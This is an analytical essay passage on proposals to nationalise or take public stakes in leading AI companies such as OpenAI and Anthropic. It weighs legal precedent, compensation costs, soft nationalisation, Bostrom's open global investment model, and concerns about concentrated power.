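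Trump has shown some sympathy for the general idea. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes him as saying that he and Sanders have "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman has talked to Sanders about how Sanders's plan overlaps with OpenAI's own idea for a public wealth fund. But the 5% stake OpenAI suggests would leave the company's managers in charge, while the 50% stake Sanders wants could be used to block almost any decision they make.

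### Seizure, purchase and compensation

The main precedent on outright seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and decided against it.

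Justice Robert Jackson added an opinion with a test that courts still use. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.

At the time, the Defense Production Act allowed the President to requisition some property, but the government told the Court the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still permits the President to take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. That law covers articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, so it's a poor fit for a commercial AI model. A president who wanted to seize a developer would therefore be much safer legally with a new law.

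Even with a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which usually means market value. The government would also have to pay if it took only the model weights, because the Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that trade secrets can be property under the same amendment.

OpenAI's March valuation gives a rough idea of what a government would pay to buy a leading AI company. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, or roughly $41 billion in today's dollars.

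| | Cost in 2026 | Compared with the Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to August 1945 | $41 billion | 1 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 1 |
| All of OpenAI | $852 billion | 21 times |
| All of OpenAI, if its owners got a 30% premium | $1.1 trillion | 27 times |

So the stake that OpenAI offered to give away was worth about as much as the entire wartime bomb project cost, adjusted for inflation. The comparison looks less extreme if we also adjust for economic growth. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.8% of one year's American GDP in total, which would be around $250 billion today, and buying OpenAI would cost a little over three times that.

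If the government borrowed the money at 4.5%, it would pay about $38 billion in interest each year, nearly the cost of another Manhattan Project. It would also take on the company's spending commitments, which in Anthropic's case are slightly larger than OpenAI's valuation.

Buying one developer wouldn't create a state monopoly, because its competitors would keep developing AI. Sanders's office estimates that a half stake in the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion. At that valuation, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, or about two years of federal spending. Congress could instead try to ban private development, as it did with fissile material in 1946, but there was no private industry to compensate then.

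### Waiting for a crash

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue that the government should take over the companies if investors give up on them, when a takeover would be cheaper. They doubt that the companies can make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors that are only slightly behind. Under their proposal, the companies' research operations would become national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run the computers.

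The US government has taken over failing companies before. In 2009 it acquired about 60% of General Motors in a bankruptcy rescue, and it sold its last shares in 2013. Schneier and Sanders want permanent public ownership, which they say would make models more transparent and free them from advertisers. They say Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

The condition Schneier and Sanders set hasn't been met. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each in November's record offering, and the price later dipped below that but reached $98.85 on 30 November. Their argument also has an internal problem, because if free models are almost as good, the public could use those without the government rescuing any company. The main reason for a rescue would then be to keep the staff, yet Schneier and Sanders want to pay them on civil service scales and let the dissatisfied leave,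 hoping that the companies' original mission would persuade others to stay. Public computing centres are the better part of the plan, since a government can build them without taking over a developer.

### A government project, or control by degrees

Price and legal difficulty would matter less to a president who thought superintelligence was close. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some form of project to build general AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that a state would leave the technology to a company in San Francisco. In his view, no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and a technology with such military power would need a government chain of command.

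Aschenbrenner called this "The Project" and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but he didn't think it required confiscation. He thought the developers might join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the Pentagon, and work for the government much as arms makers do. No such project has appeared in public, though his deadline hasn't passed. His security argument is strong, but it supports strict rules for guarding models at least as well as merging the companies.

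In their 2024 paper on soft nationalisation, Cheng and Katzke argued that as its security concerns grew, the government would gradually combine many controls, such as vetting staff, limiting customers, restricting training and placing officials inside companies. Officials mostly care about a few military and security uses, so owning the companies would add legal and political trouble without much useful control. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are also closely tied to the rest of their businesses, which makes them hard to separate.

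These are good reasons for a government that sees AI as an important but fairly normal industry. They would matter much less to officials who believed that a few months' lead could decide which country dominates the world. Cheng and Katzke allowed for full nationalisation as a last resort, but expected officials to try other controls over several years first.

The Cairo Review argues that soft nationalisation has already begun. It describes a progression from reporting rules to government permission for some models, and then to classified development and priority access in a crisis. A recent draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, though the article treats this as contingency planning.

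One problem with this forecast is that almost any regulation seems to confirm it. Drug companies need permission to sell their products and must let inspectors into their factories, but few people would call them softly nationalised. A stricter test is whether officials can make a developer build or supply something against its will. Officials tried this with Anthropic and failed, although other companies were willing to do the work.

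### Owners all over the world

In a 2025 paper, Bostrom proposes making nationalisation harder. Under his model, called open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including in rival countries. The host government still regulates the companies and can stop an unsafe product, but it promises not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. The companies also spread their data centres across several countries so that no single government can easily take everything.

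Bostrom thinks this would give powerful people in many places a reason to protect the companies instead of racing against or sabotaging them. It would also rely on existing property law, whereas a new international organisation could take years to set up. He presents the model as imperfect but better than the realistic alternatives.

Bostrom also argues that investor ownership could be fairer than a government project. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would exclude everyone else from ownership. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if everyone owns the same amount, to almost 1, if one person owns everything. If every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the world's shareholdings are slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

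That advantage is small and may not exist. Bostrom's lower figure covers shares in general, while founders, employees and early investors own large parts of AI companies. He acknowledges that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Someone with no savings would also own nothing under his model, although governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits further. The 95.8% figure is more persuasive as a warning about whom a national project would leave out than as evidence that a stock market would include those people.

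The promise not to nationalise is another weak point, because one Congress can't stop a later one from changing the law. Bostrom would like treaties to support it. He also warns that AI companies could be more tempting targets than arms makers, because they might earn vast profits, employ few people and be blamed for lost jobs. Senator Sanders introduced his bill about a year later. Bostrom also suggests that a single foreign country might hold up to 20% of a company, but it's hard to imagine Washington letting China do so.

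### Who would hold the power

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked Senator Sanders's plan because he feared that a central government AI could rewrite history, monitor Americans on a huge scale and make benefits depend on approved behaviour (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives, whom he blamed for its popularity because they had frightened people about jobs.

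Adam Thierer opposes government control mainly on economic grounds. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition lets people discover which products work, while public ownership would leave officials to choose the firms and methods. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing. (Cheng and Katzke use "soft" to mean control without ownership.) Thierer would address people's concerns through broad taxes and general regulations.

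His argument is much stronger against Senator Sanders's bill than against a passive 5% stake. Under the bill, one commission would hold half the votes at every large AI company. It could slow them all down, which American competition law makes it difficult for the companies to arrange themselves. But the commission would also lose money whenever a new competitor undercut the existing companies, so it might be tempted to protect them.

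Senator Sanders and Karpf answer that power is already concentrated in the hands of a few unelected executives. Altman partly agrees. Stocktwits' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Department Of War Blacklisting Anthropic Sets ‘Extremely Scary* quotes him as strongly preferring that elected governments have more power than private companies. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* reports that he also said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought nationalisation unlikely and called for a close partnership instead. He was defending OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement at the time, so the remarks suited his business.

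Both sides describe a real danger, but a government has powers that no company has, such as the power to arrest people. If it also owns the developer, it has to regulate itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because the two jobs conflicted. Elections don't guarantee oversight either. Bostrom points out that Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project while he was vice president. Senator Sanders's commission would be formally independent, but Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025. A president who could do the same to this commission would gain great influence over half the votes in the industry.

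Private ownership keeps the owner and the regulator separate, which helps only if the regulator has enough information and legal power to stop a company. Private ownership gives less protection against the abuses that worry Sacks, because an agency can buy surveillance tools from a willing developer without owning any shares in it. If the contract is secret, the public may know even less about it than about a government laboratory.
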